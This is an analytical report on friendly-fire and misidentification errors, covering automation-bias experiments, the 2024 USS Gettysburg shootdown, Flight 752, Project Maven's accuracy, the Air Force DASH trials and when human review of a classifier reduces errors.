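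The soldier who had shot only one friend without an aid shows what an aid-induced error might look like. In the darkest goggles he had spared all five friends without the aid, but with the imperfect aid he shot both of the friends it labeled "unknown". He also shot all 30 enemies with the aid, whereas he had failed to shoot seven of 30 without it. One man's results prove little, but they suggest that the people most at risk from an unreliable aid are those who were already careful without one.

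### Misuse and disuse

Researchers in this field call over-reliance on an aid "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Kogler designed his trial partly to follow up a laboratory experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*. As he describes it, college students looked at pictures of military terrain and decided, with help from an automated detector, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They misused the detector more than they disused it, even when it was right only 60% of the time, and they hardly adjusted their reliance to its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that the students had overestimated the detector or had not been motivated to check it, and called for a more realistic test.

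Kogler's soldiers did not adjust their use of the aid much to its reliability either. After each run they estimated how much they had relied on the aid and how much on their own eyes. On average they gave the perfect aid about 70% of the weight and the imperfect one just under 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The goggles had a far larger effect, with the aid's share rising from just under half in the clearest goggles to more than four-fifths in the darkest. This agrees with earlier laboratory research that Kogler cites, in which people used automation when they trusted it more than themselves.

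Relying on the imperfect aid was reasonable in Kogler's trial. Two-thirds of all targets were enemies, and among those the aid labelled "unknown", ten out of 12 were enemies, or 83%. A soldier who could see nothing through dark goggles and had orders to shoot enemies on sight had good reason to fire at a target labelled "unknown". The students' behaviour is harder to excuse if they could see the pictures well, but they had nothing at stake.

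A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A very accurate aid can still be safer, because it gives people fewer wrong answers to follow. For example, a crew that follows every mistake of an aid that is wrong in 1 of 100 cases makes one such error per 100 cases, while a crew that catches half the mistakes of an aid that is wrong in 10 of 100 makes five.

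### Advice about an aircraft

The newer experiments come closer to the task on the Vincennes because participants judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and the advice they receive can mistake either for the other. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to decide and part of the aircraft hidden.

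After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. But they chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, so even an adviser described as extensively tested was right only about half the time.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time contradicts a person's first answer half the time. So if people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

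Participants deferred heavily to an adviser that was no more accurate than chance, but most of them were little better themselves. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view, they were right 53% of the time on a two-choice question. Someone who knows he is guessing should listen to an adviser that researchers tell him is well tested. Following wrong advice is less excusable in the half of the rounds where no important feature was completely hidden, because participants could have checked the advice against the guide.

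Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in which people change their answers on an algorithm's advice. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

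The curve is plausible, but a changed answer is not necessarily an error, since some changes corrected a wrong answer. People with the most AI background may have judged the advice better, or they may just have been more stubborn, and stubbornness does not reduce accuracy when advice is right only half the time.

### Cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested as when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

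The civilians' results also include a direct measure of automation bias. In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, they switched from a right answer to an algorithm's wrong one in 9% of trials. That figure seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. If their first answers were right about half the time, as in practice, then wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about a quarter of the trials, and they switched in roughly a third of those.

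Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and trusted the advice more appropriately. They think West Point's teaching about AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI and were also more sceptical of it. Slightly more cadets rejected than accepted the statement that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more civilians accepted it than rejected it.

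The cadets may instead have changed their answers less often because they were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who can do a task need less advice. Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey suggests that skill explains only part of the gap. In that survey, each additional correct practice answer was associated with a drop of only about one percentage point in the rate of changing answers, and the cadets had about one more correct answer than the civilians. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the true effect of skill could be larger.

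The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were all American and mostly men, and they earned a small course bonus for taking part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The comparison between algorithm and human analyst may be the most useful part for understanding 1988. The young civilians changed their answers about a tenth more often for an algorithm than for a person, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the cadets, the difference was even smaller. In the full sample of 9,000, people preferred the human when both advisers were supposedly well tested and the algorithm when both were still in testing. Much of what these experiments record as automation bias is therefore a general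 readiness to take advice. That fits the Vincennes, whose officers relied on a colleague's spoken reports.

Kahn and colleagues call the Vincennes incident a case of algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a computer's output. But none of these experiments tested what people do when a teammate contradicts correct figures from the computer.

### Too many enemies, and the wrong people

In the Canadian simulation, friends and enemies appeared equally often, and in Kogler's trial there were twice as many enemies as friends. The Defense Science Board put the ratio over Iraq in 2003 at 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy one. At that ratio, Kogler's imperfect aid would label 1,600 friends "unknown" for every enemy. Firing at an "unknown" was right five times out of six on the rifle range, but over Iraq it would almost always have been wrong.

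One earlier estimate put the reliability of the hardware that Kogler simulated at 99%. Even at that rate, the aid would leave 40 friends without a reply for every enemy. Kogler expected reliability to be lower in the field because allied troops might not carry the device and batteries run down.

Participants in the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues shot far fewer friends when they met few enemies, and a crew that watches airliners all day would presumably do the same. The unaided error rates in the Canadian and American experiments are therefore probably far too high for such a crew. An aid would then have fewer errors to prevent, and the errors it caused would make up a larger share of the total.

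A correct aid helped laboratory staff and students playing a game as well as soldiers firing live rounds, so for this basic finding the choice of participants probably matters less than critics of student samples tend to assume. Trained soldiers still needed the aid. With the clearest goggles and no aid, Kogler's soldiers shot a third of the silhouettes wearing their own army's camouflage. How people respond to wrong advice seems to depend more on who they are, as the cadets' results suggest, so nobody should apply the civilians' figures to a trained crew.

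A combat information centre differs from all of these settings in ways that could reduce errors or add to them. Captain Rogers's crew had minutes to decide instead of seconds, and they worked as a group rather than alone at a screen, so they could check each other's work but also repeat each other's mistakes.

The table below separates the effects of the aids as far as the data allow. The figures for the live-fire trial are based on the assumption that soldiers without an aid would have shot recognised and unrecognised friends at the same rate. The figures for the Canadian experiments are reconstructed from statistical tests.

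| Experiment | Errors the aid removed | Errors it left unchanged | Errors made only because the aid was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian simulation, correct IFF device or tracker | About 8 of every 100 friends, and about 10 of every 100 enemies missed | Fewer than about 8 of every 100 friends | None possible |
| Canadian simulation, tracker 10 seconds late | Not measured | Not measured | About 18 more of every 100 friends shot than with a live tracker, perhaps 10 of them beyond the unaided level |
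| Live fire, aid that recognised every friend | All 83 friends shot without an aid | None, though soldiers still missed 9% of enemies | None possible |
| Live fire, aid that recognised 60% of friends | About 50 of the 83 | About 33 | About 5, which could be chance |
| Aircraft task, young civilians with AI advice | Not comparable, since the advice was right only half the time | Not comparable | A right answer abandoned in 9% of the easier trials |

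## What happens when identification equipment is degraded or wrongly set up?

A warship's identification equipment sometimes fails during battle. These failures are the closest real cases to a crew working without the equipment, because nobody removes it in battle as an experiment. Unlike a crew that knows it has no equipment, a crew whose equipment has failed may go on trusting it, as players in the Canadian simulation did with a late map.

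### Two missiles in the Red Sea

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier, the Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. One jet was flying as a tanker, and its two crew members ejected moments before a missile hit it. The other had just taken fuel from the tanker. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane-lengths behind, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) reports that the ship stopped this second missile, which does not match the aircrew's account.

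The cruiser fired the second missile 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025). Everyone survived. The cruiser nearly fired at a third jet, but someone on board yelled "abort".

The Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes, but TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* describes its Aegis system as one of the most modern in service, with sensors and data links that the Vincennes lacked. TWZ found the shootdown all the more puzzling because refuelling flights are slow and predictable.

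### What had failed

A modern American jet automatically identifies itself to a ship in two ways. When the ship queries it by IFF, its transponder sends an encrypted reply in Mode 5, which is newer than the Mode 4 that worked poorly over Iraq in 2003. The jet also broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, a radio data network. Another system, Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft so that they all work from the same tracks.

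All of these had problems on the Gettysburg. The IFF faults were intermittent, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Sometimes the screens showed old IFF data or no Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the computer failed to match IFF data to the pooled tracks. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days. Marine Corps Times reports an outage that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., so the link was apparently working again when the ship fired, shortly before 11:30. The investigators also listed a fault in the Link 16 position messages.

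The crew had also lost part of its radar picture. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the ship had to reduce the coverage of its main radar until shortly before it fired. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that should have filled such gaps, had a radar fault.

Official and press accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. It does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF and Hawkeye faults among the causes.

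In the passages that TWZ quotes, the investigators list the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's decision. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

### Silence from a faulty IFF

The jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators attributed the crew's mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch in the combat information centre had just changed and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Observers on the cruiser also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone who held both beliefs would conclude that an approaching object was hostile if it sent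 no friendly reply.

An invented example shows how much beliefs about the equipment matter. Suppose one in ten unexplained contacts is a missile, and missiles never reply to IFF.

| State of the ship's IFF | Friends that appear not to reply | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 1% | 92% |
| Losing half of all replies | 50% | 18% |
| None fitted | 100% | 10% |

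Silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friend with a working IFF, but only twice as likely with the faulty one. A crew that thinks its faulty IFF is working will therefore put the chance that a silent contact is a missile at 92%, when it is actually 18%. The faulty IFF never labels anyone hostile, but it misleads the crew more than having no IFF would, because a crew without IFF would not treat silence as evidence.

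Knowing about the fault might not have stopped the crew from firing. Even with an 18% chance that the contact was a missile, the decision rule from signal detection theory favours firing if missing a missile is at least four and a half times as bad as shooting down a friend, and an officer defending a carrier might well think so. But knowing about the fault should have led the crew to look for other evidence, such as the carrier's landing schedule or the jets' radio frequencies.

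Investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* and the Associated Press. The charge of automation bias is more convincing here than it was for the Vincennes, whose officers neglected their displays, but it does not apply equally to everyone aboard. Several sailors told investigators that the IFF had failed often during the deployment, so the crew as a whole had reason to distrust it. The more basic failure was that nobody told the operators who had just come on watch about the current fault, which left them with less reason to doubt the system.

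### Who doubted the identification?

Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Press accounts of the investigation describe the minutes after the first shot in more detail than those before it, so it is hard to judge how long the crew had to identify the tanker.

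At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have overruled the cruiser, but gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. To do that, he or his staff would have had to understand the mistake and get an order to the cruiser within 92 seconds.

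Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* was written months before the Navy released its findings. In it Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes earlier doubts. According to him, one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship cut back its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, the crew identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist.

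Eyer also writes that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, the IFF fault disabled this safeguard as well as misleading the operators. His account agrees with the official findings about intermittent Mode 5 and weak backup. The three specific warnings are plausible, but they are unconfirmed because they depend on informants he does not name.

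The stuck message would be the clearest example of an error that automation created, because the operator had identified the jet correctly but the equipment kept his report from the people who needed it. Saying it aloud might have worked, although a spoken warning on the Vincennes did not stop the ship from firing.

### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that they had worked through a list of drills with no time to try again when something went wrong.

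The cruiser's officers took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern. This helps explain why people on the cruiser thought the friendly aircraft had landed. Repairing the IFF would not have corrected that belief directly, but a friendly reply would have contradicted it.

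The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours. Investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have reduced the team's understanding of events, but did not show that the tired sailors made the mistakes. Because of the watch change, some people at the consoles may have been rested but badly informed.

The Gettysburg had both poor preparation and faulty equipment, so its case alone cannot show how much each contributed. Other ships offer a rough comparison. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting, and the Navy officer who briefed reporters said the IFF problem was "across the board". Yet Business Insider calls the Gettysburg's shootdown the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. The software fault alone therefore seems to have rarely led a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.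 Estimating how rarely would require knowing how often the fault appeared on other ships and how close their crews came to firing.

### The Gettysburg and the Vincennes

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct data | On the crew's own consoles | Incomplete on the cruiser; friendly tracks visible to the strike group's staff by the first shot |
| Label | "F-14", typed by an operator | "Unknown", then taken for a cruise missile |
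| Warnings to the aircraft | Repeated radio calls | None, according to a helicopter crew nearby |
| Expectation of attack | A gun battle, and intelligence warnings for the weekend | Cruise missiles and drones had attacked the group that night |
| Time | About seven minutes from detection to launch | 92 seconds between the first and second shots |
| Doubts | One man suggested that it was an airliner | "Abort" stopped a third engagement |
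| Main misplaced trust | Colleagues' spoken reports | IFF and Link 16 |

The two crews had similar reasons to expect an attack, though the Gettysburg's were probably stronger. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official as saying that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. The Vincennes was fighting boats, and no Iranian aircraft had attacked it that day.

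The biggest difference between the two cases is that the Vincennes's officers had the correct data available, while the most useful evidence of identity was missing or unreliable on the Gettysburg's displays. But The Washington Times reports that the Gettysburg's operators should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly, so they probably also missed evidence they could see.

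The lack of a warning makes sense if the crew thought they were facing missiles, since a missile has no pilot to answer. As with the Tornado in 2003, classifying an aircraft as a missile ruled out a check that might have saved it. The rules for firing also put friendly aircraft at risk. Eyer says that the ships were supposed to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly, so each lost reply made it more likely that they would shoot down a friendly aircraft.

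Despite the equipment faults, investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", because he could have understood the faults and worked around them. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. When Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, approved the report, he wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Wikoff's account is more useful because it explains why a crew that might have coped with either faulty IFF or a badly understood flight plan did not cope with both.

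### Flight 752 and a radar turned the wrong way

An identification aid can also mislead its crew if they set it up wrongly. On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

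Iran's civil aviation authority traced the misidentification to a mobile Tor missile unit, which carries its own radar. After the unit moved, its crew failed to realign the system with north, which rotated everything on the operator's screen by a little over 100 degrees. By the authority's figures, the airliner was south-east of the unit, on a bearing of about 143 degrees, and flying north-west. The operator saw it to the south-west, on a bearing of about 250 degrees, and flying north-east towards the capital, so an aircraft leaving Tehran's international airport looked like one coming in to attack.

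Rotating the picture changes an object's apparent direction but not its distance, speed or altitude, or whether it is climbing or getting closer to the unit. The error therefore removed the best evidence that this was an airliner, its departure from a civil airport, but the operator should still have seen that the aircraft was climbing. In 1988 the Vincennes's crew knew where the airliner had come from but got its climb wrong. In Iran's account, the Tor operator had the wrong origin and either overlooked the climb or gave it too little weight.

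According to the same authority, the operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required permission, and fired again about half a minute later. A working link might have saved the airliner, because people elsewhere had a correctly aligned picture and knew about the departure.

Outside investigators accepted parts of this account. A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government concluded in 2021 that the unit had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it criticised Iran for giving an incomplete explanation and for leaving the airspace open to airliners during a military alert. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, was more sceptical and listed contradictions in Iran's explanations, but she did not claim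 to have proof of intent. An Ontario judge ruled in 2021 that the missile attack was intentional, in a lawsuit that Iran did not contest.

Misidentification seems the most likely explanation, but Iran's government is the only source for the alignment error. It is a poor source because it has an interest in blaming a few soldiers for a technical slip. If Iran's account is accurate, an observer with a compass and without radar could not have made this particular mistake, though he could still have taken an unknown aircraft for an attacker on a night when he expected one.

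### A drone in the Red Sea and three jets over Kuwait

The German frigate Hessen had recently arrived in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone on 27 February 2024. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone was flying with its transponder off and that the frigate had first asked nearby allies about it. The crew looked for a second source before firing, as the Gettysburg's crew should have done, but still misidentified the drone. Checking with allies helps only if the ally who answers knows about every friendly aircraft.

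Both missiles missed the drone, which had been misidentified partly because its transponder was silent. Business Insider attributes the misses to a malfunction of the ship's radar. Because the drone was not shot down, a list of aircraft lost to friendly fire would leave this misidentification out.

Three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the incident to Kuwaiti friendly fire, citing unnamed sources. The reason for the shooting is less well supported than the attribution. It is still unconfirmed whether the jets were answering IFF queries, what the Kuwaitis thought they were shooting at, or whether any automated classifier was involved, so the losses cannot yet count as evidence for or against automation.

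### A missed drone at Tower 22

Equipment trouble can also lead people to treat an enemy as a friend. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. The next day, two unnamed officials said that the base might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, and that as a result nobody had tried to shoot it down. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) described this account as preliminary.

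The Washington Post soon cast doubt on that account by reporting another early assessment, that the base had failed to detect the drone at all, possibly because it flew too low. If so, the base never had a chance to misidentify it. Neither report was a final finding, so Tower 22 is not a confirmed case of a threat missed through misidentification, although people often cite it as one.

If the first version were right, the base would have made the opposite mistake from the Gettysburg. The cruiser's crew thought no friendly aircraft were due and shot one down, while the base would have expected a friendly drone and let an enemy through. A crew with unreliable IFF has to rely on such expectations.

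### Do crews used to automation do worse without it?

A crew that does not know its aid has failed probably does worse than a crew that never had one. The Gettysburg's operators treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of a threat, which a crew without IFF could not have done. The Canadian players with the late map similarly shot figures that had no dot beside them. These are only two cases, but both errors happened because people who relied on an aid treated a missing signal as meaningful.

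Evidence is mixed on whether crews make fewer errors when they know about a failure. Warning the Canadian players about the delay did not reduce their errors, but in 2003 the Patriot officers who had stopped trusting their display held fire, though perhaps only out of caution. Crews probably also lose skills they would need if the equipment failed, but nobody has measured how much this adds to their error rate.

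Crews who never had the equipment also misidentified aircraft, as the gunners off Sicily did in 1943. Their record is hard to compare with the Gettysburg's, because they fired at massed aircraft at close range, while the cruiser fired at tracks on a screen at night. A crew relying on eyesight could not have identified a Super Hornet or a cruise missile in the dark at missile range.

A proper test would put trained air-defence teams through the same simulated attacks under different conditions. Some teams would lose their IFF without being told, some would lose it after a warning, and others would have trained without it from the start. The test would have to count the incoming missiles that teams missed as well as the friendly aircraft they shot down, and include far more friendly aircraft than hostile ones. The experiments by Kogler and by Bryant and Smith could not show how years of dependence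 on IFF affect a crew, because their participants had only brief training in the task.

The Navy could answer part of this question from its own records by counting how often its ships in the Red Sea lost a friendly aircraft's Mode 5 reply and checking what each crew did next. That would show how often crews using automated systems make errors when an identification aid fails. The public version of the Gettysburg investigation is heavily redacted and covers only one night on one ship.

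## Does an AI classifier, alone or with a person, make fewer errors than a person?

In 1988 the crew using Aegis had to work out the type of aircraft themselves, and in 2003 Patriot applied rules that programmers had written. Newer military software learns to classify objects from examples. In trials it has been far faster than people and, in one case, much better at planning. But people did better than software in the best-known comparison of the two at recognising military objects, though that comparison is now more than two years old.

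### How a learned classifier reaches a label

Engineers could read Patriot's stored threat profiles and narrow them, as the British inquiry wanted. A learned classifier has no such profiles. Its developers collect examples, such as frames of drone video, and people label what each one shows. The software turns an image into numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable weights, and produces a score for each class it knows. A common formula converts the scores into probabilities:

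p(class) = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

During training, the software adjusts its weights to give the correct class a higher probability. Nobody programs in a description of a tank, and engineers can't simply read the weights to find out what the software has learned.

The probabilities add up to 1 across the classes that the developers chose, so a classifier whose only classes are fighter and airliner must split the full probability between those two even when the aircraft is a drone. The probabilities also depend on the mix of training examples. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless aircraft gives a new one a 95% chance of being hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. Where there are 100 harmless aircraft for every hostile one, the odds should be 19 to 100, or about 16%. Someone has to make that correction and set the machine's criterion,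 which is how high the probability must be before the software reports a threat.

A classifier can fail badly in conditions its training examples did not cover. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and some of its first models had been trained on pictures of wedding cakes and bridal veils. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, recalled in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models could not handle snow or tanks. According to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, US forces gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. Retraining can fix such a failure quickly, but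 only after someone has noticed it and collected the missing examples.

Developers building a classifier for the Gulf in 1988 would have had plenty of airliner tracks to train it on, but very few from real air attacks on ships. The classifier might well have recognised Flight 655 as an airliner, but its developers would have had little idea how often it would miss an attack.

All units running the same version of a classifier will also give the same wrong label to the same image. The Patriot batteries had this problem with hand-written rules, but a widely used classifier could spread it further. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that all six US armed services now use Maven and that NATO acquired its own version in 2025. They may not all run the same models, so a shared failure is possible but not certain.

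### Maven's error figures

Two reports of Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict, but both could be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. If the software finds 80% of 100 real objects but also marks 100 rocks and shadows, then 100 of its 180 detections (56%) are wrong.

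In the most direct comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Both figures appear to be hit rates, so without false-alarm rates they don't show whether Maven or the analysts were better at telling objects apart. If Maven had a false-alarm rate of 1% and the analysts had one of 20%, Maven's sensitivity would be 2.6 and theirs 1.8. With equal false-alarm rates, the analysts would have the higher sensitivity.

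*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives a figure only for false alarms. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. An analyst searching a 10 km by 10 km area would have to dismiss 1,000 of them. The figure per square kilometre cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate, because nobody can count all the rocks and shadows that the software correctly ignored.

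These numbers are out of date, because developers have kept retraining the models. No error rate from field use of the current Maven seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agency has accredited two imagery models, one of them Maven's, under formal criteria that include accuracy. It therefore presumably has error rates. Its director has said more about speed, telling a 2025 conference that during an exercise one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

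### A farmer in a field and a car in Barisha

Finding an object is only the first step in combat identification, and much depends on what people do next. In one case Manson reported, US forces called off a strike after they noticed a farmer walking across the field. They took about 40 seconds to see him, while the software had detected him very quickly.

The other case happened in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the men in the vehicle as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm.

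The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Shabibi's account is correct, the false alarm came from a person, who judged that the men in it were a threat. If the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the men would probably have got home. Better detection can save civilians whom people have overlooked, but it also gives people more civilians to misjudge. A detector's accuracy therefore cannot show whether it reduces mistaken attacks.

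### The Air Force trials of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called DASH, that compared software with trained military staff under time pressure. The Air Force measured the results itself. In the first two trials, developers had only a week or two to write the software.

The first trial came closest to combat identification. Staff had to decide which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. An official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". In the second trial, staff matched weapons to already identified targets. In the third, they planned whole operations, such as protecting a disabled ship.

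| Trial | Speed | Quality of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, choosing actions | Decisions seven times faster with the software | Machine and human errors about equal |
| DASH 2, matching weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds; people made three in about 16 minutes | About equal overall; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, planning operations | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best software 97% valid, people 48% |

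The Air Force announced overall validity, which does not separate false alarms from misses, so nobody can use these results to work out how often the software would mistake an airliner for a fighter.

Officials also gave differing accounts of the second trial. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software as being as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans would not work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and a reviewer could easily miss them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and a person checking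 all 6,000 as they arrived would have 0.6 seconds for each.

The third trial produced the most impressive result for AI. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports 97% for the best of several AI tools and 48% for the human staff. Picking the best tool afterwards makes the software in general look better than it was. That tool's developers had also reformatted the briefing material so that the tool could read all of it. The staff had about 20 pages to absorb and an hour to solve problems that were deliberately outside their normal training, and one of them had only two years' experience. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trials, raised most of these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He added that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

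Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large. Part of the explanation is that the staff, under pressure, forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained all of it. The Vincennes's crew likewise misremembered altitudes that their displays had shown correctly.

The Air Force held a larger trial in May 2026. Host (2026) writes in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that Ohlund reported faster decisions and said analysis was continuing.

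### When does a person improve on the machine?

Military officials usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output. Whether that reduces errors depends on the person as well as the machine. Suppose a machine sorts aircraft into hostile and harmless with an error rate of e. A reviewer corrects a share a of its errors and wrongly overrules a share b of its correct answers. Together they have an error rate of

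e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

which is lower than e only if e × a is greater than (1 − e) × b. The reviewer must correct more errors than he adds. The table shows an invented reviewer who corrects 40% of the machine's errors and overrules 5% of its correct answers, over 1,000 cases.

| Machine's errors alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Errors together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
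| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The reviewer reduces the worst machine's errors and triples the best machine's, although his skill is the same in both cases. To improve on the best machine, he would have to overrule fewer than 0.8% of its correct answers.

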